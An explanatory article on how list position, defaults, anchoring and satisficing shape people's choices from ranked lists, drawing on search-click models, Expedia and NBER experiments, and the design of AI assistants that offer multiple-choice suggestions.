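# Position, default and anchoring effects when people choose from ranked lists of AI suggestions

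## What a ranked list of suggestions asks of the person choosing

A ranked list is a set of options that a system has put in order, with the highest-rated option at the top. Search engines, online shops and police fingerprint databases all return such lists. AI assistants now produce them too, offering several answers or courses of action and leaving the choice to a person. Psychologists, economists and web search researchers have long studied how people choose from lists, and they find that the choice depends on the arrangement as well as the options. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), a comparison of people with language-model agents, treats this as well documented, citing eye-tracking studies and click logs from search engines.

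Suppose a programmer asks a coding assistant to add user accounts to a small web application. The assistant reads the code, finds four workable approaches and stops to ask which one to take. The first option, marked "Recommended", is sign-in through an outside identity service. The others, in order, are one-time links sent by email, a ready-made library that runs on the company's own server, and a password system written from scratch. Each option has a line of explanation, which the programmer may only half read before choosing.

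Some AI products ask users to choose from short lists of options. Anthropic documents a tool that lets its assistant Claude ask the user multiple-choice questions, each with two to four options, when a task has several valid approaches. Rao (2026), in *Feat: request user input tool*, specified two or three options for OpenAI's coding agent Codex and told the model to put the recommended one first and mark it as recommended. The specification allows five words for an option's name and one short sentence for its consequences, so the person has very little text on which to base a decision.

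### Position, default and anchoring

Three influences bear on the programmer's pick, and in this layout they all favour the outside identity service.

A position effect is how much an option's place in the list changes the chance that someone chooses it, when the option itself stays the same. If 60% of programmers chose the outside service when it was listed first and 45% chose it when it was listed third, the position effect between those two places would be 15 percentage points. Part of the reason may be that some people never read as far as the third option. The chance that a person looks at the option in a given place is called its examination probability. *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (2026) similarly defines position bias as users' tendency to interact more with higher items, whatever their relevance. It also warns against confusing this with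 the position bias that language models show when they rank or select items, which is a separate phenomenon with separate causes.

A default is the option that takes effect if the person does nothing, or that is already selected when the list appears. Claude's questions have no default of the first kind, because the work pauses until the person answers. But the application that displays the question could create the second kind by highlighting the top option so that pressing Enter accepts it. A "Recommended" label is similar to a default, because it marks one option as the one to choose unless there is a reason not to.

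Anchoring occurs when a value or suggestion that someone sees early pulls their later judgements towards it. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) describes it as relying too heavily on an initial suggestion, a definition taken from Tversky and Kahneman (1974). The programmer who reads about the outside service first may then compare every other option with it, so that running a library on the company's own server looks like extra work when it might otherwise have looked normal. Even a person who rejects the first suggestion may end up closer to it than they would have been without seeing it.

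These effects are separate from automation bias, which means giving a machine's output more weight than its accuracy warrants. Automation bias concerns the source of a suggestion, so it could lead the programmer to accept even a lone suggestion. The other effects could also arise with a list drawn up by a human colleague, which would still have a first and a last item.

An experimenter can separate the influences by changing one feature at a time. Shuffling the order while keeping the label on the outside service isolates the effect of position, and moving the label while keeping the order fixed isolates the effect of the recommendation. Measuring anchoring requires varying what people see first, then asking for their opinion of something else. Usage logs from a tool that follows the Codex specification can't be used to separate these effects, because the top suggestion is always the one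 with the label.

### Lists in memory and lists on a screen

Serial-position effects sound similar to position effects in choice, but the term comes from research on memory. In the usual experiment, people hear a list of words and then recall as many as they can, in any order. They recall the first few and last few words best and those in the middle worst, so a graph of recall against position is U-shaped. The standard explanation is that people rehearse the early words more and still have the last ones in short-term memory when recall begins. Having to count backwards for half a minute before answering removes most of the advantage of the last words but not that of the first.

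When a list stays on the screen, the programmer doesn't have to remember the options. The fourth option gains nothing from being the most recently read, and it will be missed if the programmer stops reading at the second. People who read a visible list from the top will probably choose options less often the further down they appear, with no rise at the end. This pattern depends on whether they can still look at the options when they choose. Users have to rely on memory, much as in the recall experiment, when a voice assistant reads four options aloud or when the first suggestion in a long chat has scrolled out of sight.

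### The highest-ranked acceptable option

Suppose the company requires customer data to stay on its own servers, and the assistant does not know this. That rule excludes the outside identity service. An option is acceptable if it would meet the chooser's own standard on full inspection, and the other three options are acceptable. The highest-ranked acceptable option is the email links. A person who inspects the options in turn and takes the first that meets their standard, without looking for the best, is satisficing. If they start at the top and inspect accurately, they will choose the email links.

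People choosing from a list can make two kinds of error. A false acceptance is choosing an option they would have rejected after inspecting it fully, as when the programmer takes the outside service because its one-line description leaves out where the data go. A miss is rejecting or overlooking an acceptable option, as when the programmer wrongly believes that email links also need an outside service and moves on to the library. After a miss the search continues and may still end well, as it does here with the library, whereas a false acceptance ends the search on something unacceptable. One choice can also contain both errors, and when nothing on the list is acceptable, any pick is a false acceptance. Anthropic allows for that last case by letting applications add an "Other" line for free text, because the options Claude offers will not always cover what a user wants.

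People make the same two errors when they judge a single suggestion. Beck and colleagues had 2,784 people check suggested emissions figures against tables from company reports. They distinguish undercorrection, which is overlooking a mistake (a false acceptance), from overcorrection, which is changing a correct suggestion (a miss). Participants corrected less when correcting took extra work. This may also affect how often people choose "Other" in a list, since rejecting every option requires typing.

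People can overlook correct suggestions and be misled by wrong ones in the same experiment. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave lay participants 191 questions on which the model GPT-5-mini had little confidence, and showed them the model's two likeliest answers, each with a brief explanation. On 20 questions, one of the suggestions was correct but the majority of participants did not adopt it. On another 15, both suggestions were wrong and the majority answered incorrectly, although people without the suggestions had answered correctly. On 24 others, participants benefited from adopting a correct suggestion, and on 18 they resisted two wrong ones. These four groups make up only 77 of the 191 questions, so the counts are not error rates. In two of the datasets, the correct answer that participants passed over was often the second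 suggestion. Xu and colleagues think this may be anchoring on the first. It could equally be a position effect, or a reasonable guess that the model had listed its likelier answer first.

The highest-ranked acceptable option meets the chooser's standard, but it may not be the best one on the list. Suppose the four approaches are worth 3, 8, 6 and 5 to the programmer, from the top of the list down, and anything worth at least 5 is acceptable. The email links, in second place, are then both the highest-ranked acceptable option and the best. If the middle two values are swapped, the email links are worth 6 and the third option is worth 8, so a programmer who stops at the email links gives up two points without knowing it. The highest-ranked acceptable option is the best choice only if no acceptable option further down is worth more to the chooser.

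Whether this holds depends on whose interests the ranking reflects. If it fully matched the chooser's preferences, the top option would be the best, and if that option failed the standard, so would everything below it. Inspecting the options matters when the match is only partial. The assistant may rank sensibly on the information it has while the programmer knows something more, such as the rule about servers. In that case, taking the first option that meets the rule is good practice. If the ranking reflects someone else's interests, such as those of an identity service that pays for placement, the highest-ranked acceptable option is the one that suits that service best among those the chooser will accept.

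### What choice counts can and cannot show

Suppose the maker of the coding assistant finds in its logs that 70 of 100 programmers took the first option. A raw count like this can't separate the effect of position from the effect of quality, because ranking is meant to put the options people are most likely to want first. If the first option is right for 70 of the 100, programmers who read every line carefully and would choose the same option in any order would produce this count. Programmers who press Enter without reading could produce it too.

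This problem can easily arise by accident. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* analyses an experiment in which people and language-model agents chose among 48 songs. In one condition, the songs were listed in order of popularity, and choices were concentrated on the popular ones. According to the paper, some of this concentration may have come from a preference for songs early in the list and had little to do with the displayed recommendation counts. If so, this preference affected people much more than the agents, and the paper's measures overstate how strongly people follow popularity relative to the agents.

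Randomising the order breaks the link between position and quality, because a good option is then as likely to be last as first. But the order also has to be balanced in the sample that people actually see. *PerSo* (2026), a test of how well language models judge persuasion, randomised the order of two persuaders and could measure position bias directly from the models' answers. Of 15 models, 12 chose the first option between 45% and 58% of the time. The human annotators, however, saw a sample in which the correct answer was mostly second. Their leaning toward the second option therefore partly reflects correct judgements, and the paper advises caution in interpreting it.

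Xu and colleagues' test questions included GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. Because of how the source file was arranged, the correct answer always appeared as option 1. Participants chose option 1 in 38.2% of 513 answers, compared with 20.9% of 1,618 answers on the other multiple-choice tests, where the options were in random order. The difference is far too large to be due to chance (z = 7.89), and Xu and colleagues interpret it as evidence of positional bias, using 25% as the expected rate.

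On GPQA, though, choosing option 1 and answering correctly were the same act. The 38.2% is an accuracy score as much as a position count, and it agrees with the 38.3% that the paper gives as individual human accuracy on the portion of GPQA it used for testing. Let k be the share of answers that come from knowledge and g the share of guesses that fall on option 1. Then

share choosing option 1 = k + (1 − k) × g.

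This is one equation with two unknowns. If guesses spread evenly over the four options, g is 25% and k is 17.6%, which means people knew or found the answer about one time in six and position had no effect. If nobody knew or found the answer, k is zero and g is 38.2%, a strong pull towards the first position. Every mixture in between fits equally well. Participants could search the internet and consult other AI tools, so at least part of the excess over 25% probably comes from people knowing or finding the answer.

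With shuffled options the algebra changes. Correct answers now fall evenly on all N places, and

share choosing option 1 = k/N + (1 − k) × g.

This equals 1/N if and only if g does, regardless of how much people know. Any departure from 1/N in a large sample therefore suggests a position effect. The departure is smaller when more people know the answer, because they pick it wherever it appears in the list.

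By this test, there is no preference for the first place, because 20.9% is below 25%. But 25% is the right benchmark only for questions with four options, and the study kept multiple-choice questions with two to eleven. If half the answers had come from four-option questions and half from ten-option ones, the rate expected with no preference would be 17.5%, and 20.9% could indicate a mild preference. Shuffling the GPQA options and asking the same questions again would have shown whether there was a preference on GPQA.

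Even a clean null result in these tests would not apply to a programmer choosing from a ranked list of suggestions. The test options had no ranking or labels, so participants had no reason to think the first was better than the fourth. Participants were also being paid to answer, with a suggested limit of ten minutes per question and at most eleven options to read. Someone looking at a page of search results has not set aside time to read them all and has no duty to, so they may never look at the lower ones.

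## How attention falls with rank and how the fall is measured

Search engines log clicks, and a click shows that someone looked at an option and thought it worth opening. When there is no click, the person may have considered the option and rejected it, or may never have looked at it. Researchers usually can't track people's eyes, so they estimate the probability that someone looks at a given rank, called the examination probability, from how clicks change when the same option appears at different ranks. This requires a model of how people read a list, and most of the work builds on the position-based model or the cascade model.

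### Two models of reading a list

The position-based model breaks a click into two independent events. The person examines the option, with a probability that depends only on its rank, and finds it attractive, with a probability that depends only on the option:

P(click) = P(examined at this rank) × P(option attractive).

Suppose people always examine rank 1 and examine rank 5 one time in five. If 40% of the people who examine an option click it, it will get clicks from 40% of people at rank 1 and 8% at rank 5, whatever the options at the other ranks. Demsyn-Jones (2022), in *Measurement and Applications of Position Bias in a Marketplace Search Engine*, compares this to a visitor who generates a random number at each rank to decide whether to look there.

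An option is "attractive" if it appeals to the person based on what the list shows, such as a title and a line of text. It may still fail the person's standard when they inspect it in full.

In the cascade model, the person reads from the top, takes the first attractive option and stops. Examination then depends on the options higher up. As *Online Learning to Rank in Stochastic Click Models* (2017) sets out, the chance that someone reaches rank k is the chance that nothing above it attracted them:

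P(examined at rank k) = (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) × … × (1 − aₖ₋₁),

where a₁ is the probability that the first option is attractive, and so on down the list. Everyone examines rank 1. This is satisficing, except that the person judges each option by its summary and doesn't inspect it fully.

The models differ in how the first option's appeal affects clicks on the fifth. Suppose the fifth option attracts 40% of those who examine it, as before, and the options at ranks 2, 3 and 4 attract 10% each. If the first option attracts 80%, the cascade model predicts that 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 15% of people, will reach rank 5 and about 6% will click there. If the first option attracts only 10%, about 66% will reach rank 5 and 26% will click there. The position-based model predicts that 8% will click on the fifth option in both cases.

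The cascade and position-based models also predict different effects from reordering a list. Under the cascade model, the chance that a person clicks on anything is one minus the product of each option's chance of failing to attract them, and that product is the same in any order. Reordering therefore changes which option people choose but not how many people choose something. Under the position-based model, putting the attractive options where people look also raises the total number of clicks.

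### Which model fits web searches

Craswell and Taylor (2008), in *An experimental comparison of click position-bias models*, compared models of how rank affects clicks on a major search engine. For a subset of users, they swapped two neighbouring results on the first page, such as the first and second or the ninth and tenth. Each pair therefore appeared in both orders, and they tested how well each model explained the difference in clicks. The models included the cascade model, a position-based model in which attention simply decays down the page, and a model in which some users click on the first result whatever it is.

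The cascade model explained the clicks best overall. *On Search Engine Evaluation Metrics* (2013), a dissertation that reviews the experiment, reports that the experiment used over 100,000 data sets and that the position-based model did barely better than a baseline with no position effect. The cascade model's advantage came entirely from the top of the page. It did very well when the swap involved ranks 1 and 2, well for ranks 2 and 3, and unremarkably for ranks 3 and 4. From rank 4 down, it did worse than the baseline.

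At rank 5, the cascade model predicted clicks less accurately than a model that assumes position doesn't matter. Craswell and Taylor explained that position has only a small effect at lower ranks, and that the data there are noisy because clicks are rare. *On Search Engine Evaluation Metrics* suggests another reason. Some people search for one particular site, which usually appears near the top, and they stop when they find it, as the cascade model assumes. People who want information on a broad subject often need several results, and they may account for a larger share of the clicks further down.

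The small effect at lower ranks is easy to misread because swapping the results at ranks 5 and 6 shows only the difference between those two positions. If people look at both positions about equally rarely, the swap will change clicks little, even though either result would get far more clicks at the top.

Later data also count against a strict version of the cascade model, in which a reader stops only at an attractive option or the end of the list. Thumbtack, where Demsyn-Jones works, is an online marketplace for hiring plumbers, cleaners and other professionals, and it records how far visitors scroll. Some visitors leave without contacting anyone or seeing the whole list, and others contact several professionals. Among visitors who contacted exactly two from the same list, about 30% contacted the lower-ranked one first. Evidently, many had looked further down the list before going back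 up.

Researchers have loosened the cascade model to allow for some of this behaviour. In one extension, the person can click on several results and stops after a satisfying one. In another, the person skips some results and becomes more likely to give up the further they get from the last useful one. *Cascading Bandits* (2015) acknowledges that such extensions explain click data better, but uses the original model because it is simpler and fits reasonably well. Thumbtack adopted the position-based model, which doesn't assume that visitors read in a particular order, so backtracking doesn't violate it.

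That flexibility makes the meaning of "examined" less precise. Demsyn-Jones looked at searches in which visitors had scrolled far enough for at least ten professionals to have been fully on screen. Contacts still fell more steeply with rank than the company's estimate of quality did. Visitors may have scrolled past some names without considering them, or may have trusted the order. An examination probability estimated from clicks can therefore reflect more than whether an option was in view.

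### Hotels in random order

In an experiment, the travel site Expedia showed some people searching for hotels its usual ranking and showed others the hotels in random order. Ursu used the data in *The Power of Rankings* (dissertation 2016, journal article 2018) to test whether rank changes which hotels people open and, separately, whether it changes what they book once they have seen a hotel's photographs and reviews on its page, because click counts don't distinguish the two effects.

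The data cover 166,036 searches over eight months in 2012 and 2013, with an average of 27 hotels on the first page. Just under a third of the searches showed the random order. Some rooms in the raw files had recorded prices of more than $19 million a night, and Ursu's cleaning cut the data from 9.9 million rows to 4.5 million.

People still opened hotels near the top much more often in the random lists, where a hotel's position was unrelated to its quality. The table gives Ursu's estimates for each group of positions compared with positions 21 and beyond, after controlling for price, stars, reviews and other features of the hotel and the search.

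| Place in the random list | Extra chance that people opened the hotel | Extra chance of a booking once opened |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | +6.2 points | 0.0 points |
| 6–10 | +2.7 points | −0.1 points |
| 11–15 | +1.4 points | −0.1 points |
| 16–20 | +0.8 points | −0.2 points |

The differences in the middle column are large relative to the overall rate, since people opened only about 4.4% of the hotels they were shown in these lists. They shrink quickly, mostly within the first ten places. None of the differences in the last column is distinguishable from zero. Roughly 7% of opened hotels in the random lists led to a booking, and the margin of error for the top five places is about 0.6 percentage points either way, so any effect of rank on whether people book a hotel they have opened must be fairly small. Higher-placed hotels still sold more rooms overall, because more people opened them.

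In Expedia's own ranking, both figures fell with rank, probably because Expedia had put the hotels people wanted at the top. Someone with only those data would have concluded instead that a high position makes people more likely to book a hotel they have already inspected.

Ursu estimated the dollar value of rank using a model in which going further down the list takes the consumer effort. The published version of *The Power of Rankings* puts the average value of one place in the list at $1.92. Earlier estimates, from lists in their usual order, were generally higher, and one reached $35.

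Ursu also tested whether the effect came from effort. Expedia often filled the fifth place with an advertisement for an unnamed hotel at a discount, which pushed the fifth hotel down to sixth place. People had no new reason to think less of that hotel, since it was still the fifth one listed, but they had to go further to reach it. They opened it 1.8 percentage points less often, which supports the idea that people open fewer hotels lower down because getting there takes effort. The evidence isn't strong, because the estimate has a standard error of 1 percentage point and the data don't show whether people clicked on the advertisement itself.

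Expedia released only searches with at least one click, which leaves out people who looked at the list and left. The data also over-represent searches that ended in a booking, so the absolute rates don't describe Expedia's visitors as a whole. Ursu argues that comparisons between ranks still hold because the selection applied to whole searches, not to particular ranks. Economists have since accepted the broad finding, and Greminger (2022) cites it when describing the influence of list order on what people inspect and buy as well established.

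### First place in an economics mailing

The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research organisation, emails a list of its new working papers to more than 23,000 subscribers every Monday. *It's Good to Be First* (Feenberg, Ganguli and colleagues, 2017) studied 2,110 papers from 104 weeks of these emails. A typical email listed about 20 papers.

Each weekly email listed papers in the order in which staff finished the administrative checks on them. This order wasn't randomised, but authors couldn't predict it, and the employee who compiled the list had never been asked for a better place. Feenberg and colleagues found no link between a paper's place and signs of quality such as a highly cited author. Place did depend on the day a paper was submitted and how long its checks took, so they controlled for both. They also compared papers only with others in the same week's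 email.

Papers in first place got 33% more views, about 30% more downloads and 27% more citations. The citation figure comes from papers announced in 2012 and 2013, so that later authors had time to cite them. These percentages are approximations read from a logarithmic scale, and converting them exactly gives about 39%, 34% and 31%. Papers in second place had no clear advantage. Below that, views and downloads fell by about 1% with each further place, but citations did not fall steadily.

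Expertise reduced the effect of list position only slightly. Being listed first raised views by 28% among subscribers with university email addresses, compared with 34% among all subscribers in the same version of the analysis. The authors conclude in the working-paper version that list placement can manipulate even expert searchers. The effect on views also appeared larger in weeks with more than 20 papers.

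Papers listed last got about 10% more views and 17% more downloads than those just above them. Memory experiments regularly produce a similar rise for the last items, but it is more surprising here because people can see the whole email. Feenberg and colleagues suggest that subscribers skim the list, and that both ends stand out when they do. Some subscribers may also go back to the email later to look for titles they remember. Thumbtack also found slight upturns at the bottom of its pages.

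The cascade model has trouble explaining these upturns if the last paper is no better than the others on average, because a reader who works down from the top can't be more likely to reach the last paper than the one before it. The position-based model can fit the rise because it lets each rank have any examination probability, but it doesn't explain why the rise occurs.

One result in the study does resemble what the cascade model predicts when the first option is good. In weeks when the first paper had a highly cited author, the second paper seemed to get fewer views and downloads than usual. There were only five such weeks, so this is weak evidence at most.

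Being listed first in the mailing raised views, downloads and citations by similar proportions, so downloads per view hardly changed. As in the Expedia hotel data, position had a large effect on what people opened and a much smaller effect on what they did afterwards.

That finding may not apply to lists where people choose without opening anything. A programmer who picks from a coding assistant's four one-line descriptions reads and decides in the same step. Unlike someone who opens a hotel's page before booking, the programmer has no later inspection to correct a hurried reading.

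### Correcting for position

Designers who know how often people examine each rank can correct click rates for position. In the position-based model, an option's click rate is its attractiveness multiplied by the examination probability of its rank, so dividing the click rate by that probability gives the attractiveness.

Suppose a site shows a list 1,000 times. Option A, at rank 1, gets 300 clicks, and option B, at rank 5, gets 80. People always examine rank 1 and examine rank 5 with probability 0.2. Then

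A: (300 ÷ 1,000) ÷ 1.0 = 0.30

B: (80 ÷ 1,000) ÷ 0.2 = 0.40.

B is the better option, even though it gets only about a quarter as many clicks as A. Of the roughly 200 people who looked at B, 80 clicked it (about 40%), while 300 of the 1,000 people who looked at A clicked it (30%).

Ranking systems that learn from clicks use inverse propensity scoring to correct for differences in attention across ranks. *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work* (2020) describes it as weighting each click inversely to the probability that the person examined the option. If people examine rank 5 one-fifth as often as rank 1, a click at rank 5 counts five times as much. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (2016) shows that under the position-based model the correction gives the right answer on average, provided that every rank has some chance of being examined. If people never look at rank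 30, there are no clicks from that rank to reweight.

Researchers usually set the examination probability of rank 1 to 1 and express the others relative to it, though the true probability may be lower. If people examined rank 1 only 90% of the time and rank 5 only 18% of the time, the true figures for A and B would be 0.33 and 0.44, and B would still be ahead by the same ratio.

An error in the ratio between ranks matters much more. If people examined rank 5 with probability 0.3 instead of 0.2, B's attractiveness would be 80 ÷ 300, or about 0.27, and A would be the better option. A becomes the better option once the probability exceeds about 0.267, which is not far from 0.2. An error in the other direction can produce an impossible result. Assuming a probability of 0.05 would give B an attractiveness of 1.6, meaning that 160% of the people who examined it found it attractive.

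Even with the right probability, estimates for lower options are less certain, because the correction magnifies chance variation along with the clicks. With 1,000 displays, the standard error is about 0.014 for A's 0.30 and about 0.043 for B's 0.40. *Position bias in features* (2024) tested corrected click rates as an input to ranking systems. The corrected rates led to nearly optimal rankings in ideal conditions, but they varied more when the position effect was stronger, and inaccurate estimates of that effect led to poor performance.

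A rank may also have no single correct examination probability. In the cascade example, an option that attracted 40% of those who examined it got clicks from 6% of people when it sat below a good first option and from 26% when it sat below a poor one. Dividing both rates by 0.2 gives about 0.29 and 1.31 for the same option. So if people read as the cascade model describes, the correction undervalues options below strong ones and overvalues those below weak ones. People may also search differently for different purposes, so *Revisiting the Examination Hypothesis with Query Specific Position Bias* (2010) lets examination probabilities vary with the query.

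### Finding the examination probabilities

The most direct way to measure examination is to shuffle the whole list for some visitors. If rank 5 then gets a fifth as many clicks as rank 1, its relative examination probability is 0.2.

Thumbtack decided against full shuffling. Demsyn-Jones expected it to produce noticeably bad results, which would lose the company successful matches and perhaps harm its reputation. Shuffling could also distort the measurement, because people who notice that a list is in no sensible order may stop relying on the order and look at a fixed number of options equally. The measured probabilities would then be wrong for the normal list. The same objection may apply to the Expedia experiment, although people there still opened far more hotels near the top.

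Thumbtack instead swapped one randomly chosen pair of neighbours in each treated list. Swaps between two neighbouring ranks give the examination probability of the lower position relative to the one above it. Multiplying these ratios for ranks 1 to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4 and 4 to 5 gives the examination probability of rank 5 relative to rank 1. Visitors are unlikely to notice such a small change, but errors in the ratios can compound. If each of the four ratios were 10% too high, a true relative probability of 0.2 would appear as 0.29, which is enough to put A ahead of B.

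Researchers have also tried to avoid randomisation by statistically adjusting ordinary logs for the quality of the options. This works only if the adjustment captures everything that makes an option attractive. For example, if customers prefer professionals with friendly photographs, and the ranking tends to put those professionals first, an analysis that ignores photographs will overestimate the effect of rank.

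### How uncorrected choices entrench an order

Many ranking systems use past choices to order later lists. Expedia's ranking took account of a hotel's earlier clicks and purchases, according to Ursu, and *Position bias in features* describes past click rates as potentially important inputs for systems that keep updating. Unless such a system corrects for position, it partly learns from the effects of its own earlier rankings.

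Suppose the site in the example ranks options by their raw click rates. A has 300 clicks per 1,000 displays and B has 80, so A stays first and B stays fifth. The next 1,000 displays produce about the same counts. After ten rounds, the site has about 3,000 clicks for A and 800 for B, and this larger sample still supports the same mistaken ranking.

If B had started at the top, it would have received 400 clicks per 1,000 displays, and A, at rank 5, would have received 60. The raw counts would then have favoured B just as firmly. A ranking based on raw clicks therefore keeps whichever option starts in first place there. Users choose one of these two options 380 times per 1,000 displays with A on top and would do so 460 times with B on top, but this loss can't be seen in the raw click rates.

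Better options can't easily rise. To overtake A on raw clicks from rank 5, an option would have to attract more than 150% of the people who examined it, which is impossible. An option at rank 2 has a better chance because more people examine it. If the examination probability there were 0.6, the option would overtake A by attracting more than half of the people who examined it. The system can therefore correct large ranking errors between adjacent options while leaving smaller ones in place indefinitely.

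Thumbtack had this problem in its early rankings, which learned from clicks and contacts without correcting for position. The company used the results of its swaps to build a model with corrected inputs, and later one that also corrected the choices it learned from. Demsyn-Jones reports that each new model, as part of a wider ranking system, improved the company's overall marketplace figures. This is a company's account of its own product, but we would expect such an improvement if the old rankings had been placing good options too low.

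The same loop could form if the maker of a coding assistant trained it on the options that programmers picked. If the assistant usually recommends an outside identity service and puts it first, programmers who read only the top line will accept it, and the next version will be trained on those choices as if they showed a preference for outside identity services. The maker could break the loop by sometimes swapping two neighbouring options, as Thumbtack did.

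Sometimes the feedback loop involves people and institutions. A paper that happened to come first in one of the NBER's Monday emails collected about 27% more citations, and universities use citation counts in promotion decisions. After Feenberg and colleagues reported the citation effect, the NBER began randomising the order separately for each email it sends, so different subscribers can see different papers first.

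## How reliably people stop at the first acceptable option

A person who looks at an option still has to decide whether to take it or read on. One rule is satisficing, which means taking the first option that meets one's standard. Economists have worked out what this rule implies for choices from lists, and experiments have tested how closely people follow it.

### Satisficing as a rule

Herbert Simon proposed satisficing in 1955 as an alternative to the assumption that people always find the best option. In Salant (2011), *Procedural Analysis of Choice Rules with Applications to Bounded Rationality*, a satisficer who finds no option satisfactory takes the last one on the list. That suits someone who must choose and can't go back, such as a driver running out of parking spaces. But a programmer who dislikes all four of a coding assistant's suggestions can usually reject them all.

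*A model of choice from lists* (Rubinstein and Salant, 2006) studies which rules for choosing from lists are consistent. A choice rule picks one option from every possible list, and the same options in a different order count as a different list. The paper's main condition is partition independence. A rule meets this condition if choosing from the whole list always gives the same result as cutting the list in two, choosing from each part, and then choosing between the two winners in their original order.

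Satisficing passes the test. Only the outside identity service on the coding assistant's list is unacceptable, and a satisficing programmer picks the email links, the first acceptable option. If the programmer cuts the list in the middle, the first acceptable option is the email links in the first half and the ready-made library in the second. The email links come before the library, so the programmer ends up with the same choice as from the whole list.

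With some natural ways of reading a list, splitting the list in half can change what a person chooses. Suppose four options are worth 5, 3, 8 and 6 to the chooser, from the top down, and the chooser reads only the first two and takes the better one. From the whole list, they take the option worth 5. If they choose from each half and then between the two winners, worth 5 and 8, they take the 8. The same thing happens if a person stops as soon as the options start to get worse, because on the whole list they stop at the 3 and take the 5.

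Rubinstein and Salant proved that a rule is partition independent if and only if it amounts to grading every option, with ties allowed, and taking an option with the highest grade on the list. Position matters only for breaking ties, and within any one grade the person must always take the first option or always take the last. Satisficing has two grades, pass and fail. The satisficer takes the first option that passes, or the last option if all of them fail.

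A satisficer is therefore consistent in the same sense as someone who always finds the best option, but uses coarser grades. With finer grades, a programmer who preferred the library to the email links would choose the library whichever was listed first.

### Why simpler rules depend on order

Grading options more finely takes more memory, and Salant measures how much. In his model, a person reads one option at a time and carries forward a "state", meaning whatever they need to remember about the options so far. The complexity of a rule is the smallest number of states needed to follow it. A satisficer needs only one, because they only have to remember that they haven't found an acceptable option yet.

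Someone who wants the best option has to remember the best one seen so far. If n different options could appear on a list, this takes n − 1 memory states, because the person can stop as soon as they see the very best option and doesn't need a state for it. For a travel agent, n counts every flight on sale.

Salant proved that any rule with fewer than n − 1 states, where n is the number of possible options, must depend on order for at least one pair of options. Suppose a rule gives the same choice from every pair whichever option comes first. The person can stop immediately on at most one option, because if they did so on both x and y, they would choose whichever came first. Each of the other options must leave the person in a different state when it comes first, because otherwise they wouldn't know which one to go back to. The rule therefore needs at least n − 1 states.

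Economists call this kind of dependence on presentation a framing effect. The theorem doesn't predict how large the effect will be, and it leaves out the effort of inspecting each option. Memory also matters little when four options stay on the screen. It matters more when there are many options, as in Salant's example, an internal American Airlines study from 1981. Travel agents booked the first flight on their screens 53% of the time, and almost 92% of bookings came from the first screen. These are raw counts, so part of the pattern may be due to good flights being listed first. But smaller airlines alleged that American and United were manipulating the order in their booking systems, and the US government later regulated the displays.

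Salant also found that when a person can use only a few memory states, the rules that give the best results on average are forms of satisficing in which the standard shifts with what the person has already seen. Options near the top have an advantage under these rules, and the last option can have one too. Order effects can therefore appear even when someone makes the best use of a limited memory.

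### Lists of sums

Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011), in *Search and Satisficing*, tested whether people satisfice by asking students at New York University to choose from lists of sums. Each option was an amount of money written in words, like "seven plus three minus two". The students received the amounts they chose in two randomly selected rounds, so they had a reason to prefer larger ones, and the experimenters knew which option was best. The lists had 10, 20 or 40 options, and each sum had three or seven additions and subtractions. Most amounts were small, averaging about $4, with a maximum of $35.

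In the ordinary version of the task, 22 students made 657 choices with no time limit. They missed the best option almost 38% of the time and gave up an average of $3.12 a round, or 17% of the largest amount available.

Final choices show little about how someone searched, so a second version recorded students' choices during the search. The 76 students in this version could change their selection at any time during a two-minute round. The experimenters counted only the option each student had selected at a random moment, which the students didn't know in advance. Students therefore had a reason to keep the best option they had found so far selected, so the sequence of selections shows how the search went.

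| Options in the list | Operations in each sum | Missed the best (ordinary version) | Missed the best (recorded version) | Estimated stopping level (recorded version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 7% | 11% | $9.54 |
| 10 | 7 | 24% | 47% | $6.36 |
| 20 | 3 | 22% | 26% | $11.18 |
| 20 | 7 | 56% | 59% | $9.95 |
| 40 | 3 | 29% | 38% | $15.54 |
| 40 | 7 | 65% | 81% | $10.84 |

Students did worse in the recorded version partly because of the time limit. Adding only the limit to the ordinary version raised the average failure rate from 33.7% to 39.5%, compared with 43.6% in the recorded version. The rest of the gap may come from the payment scheme, since an improvement made late in the round was less likely to count.

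The stopping level is the amount above which students tended to stop looking. Caplin and colleagues estimated it by comparing the amounts at which students carried on with the amounts at which they stopped. A single level for each type of list correctly described about 86% of these decisions for the short sums and 78% for the long ones, compared with 50% for guessing. Students who found a large amount straight away finished quickly, while those who switched most often took longest. With a fixed time budget, they would have stopped at about the same time whatever they found.

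Students probably never worked out many of the options they missed. Caplin and colleagues fitted a model in which students read every option but sometimes got the sums wrong. It predicted that students would miss the best of 40 long sums 44% of the time, but they actually missed it 81% of the time. Arithmetic errors that large would also have led students to switch to worse options much more often than they did.

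These failure rates don't measure how often students missed the highest-ranked acceptable option, because a satisficer who accepts anything worth at least $10 would stop at a $12 option even if a $20 option were further down the list.

About 53% of the students in the recorded version mostly worked from the top of the screen to the bottom. These students found the best option less often the lower it was, while its position made little difference to the others. The top-to-bottom readers were also less thorough when the sums were long. If they had evaluated every option correctly on the way down, their current selection would always have been at least as good as everything above it. This was true in about 92% of cases with short sums but only about 58% with long ones, so they had evidently skipped or misjudged some options.

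Another experiment mixed short and long sums in one list, and students tended to start with the short ones. Caplin and Dean (2010), in *Enhanced Choice Experiments*, note that people who read this way miss the best option when it is complicated, even if it is near the top. Users could likewise overlook a coding assistant's first suggestion if its description is much harder to follow than the others'.

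### Why the stopping level rose

The stopping levels in the table rise with the length of the list, which is a puzzle for the standard theory of search. In the simplest version, looking at each option has a fixed cost, and the searcher knows how good options tend to be and can go back to an earlier one. They should keep looking as long as the expected gain from one more option exceeds the cost of evaluating it. The best stopping level is the amount at which the two are equal:

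expected gain from one more option = cost of evaluating it.

This equation doesn't include the length of the list, so the stopping level should be the same for 10 options as for 40. A student holding $10 gains as much on average from the next sum whether it is the last on the list or there are 30 more after it.

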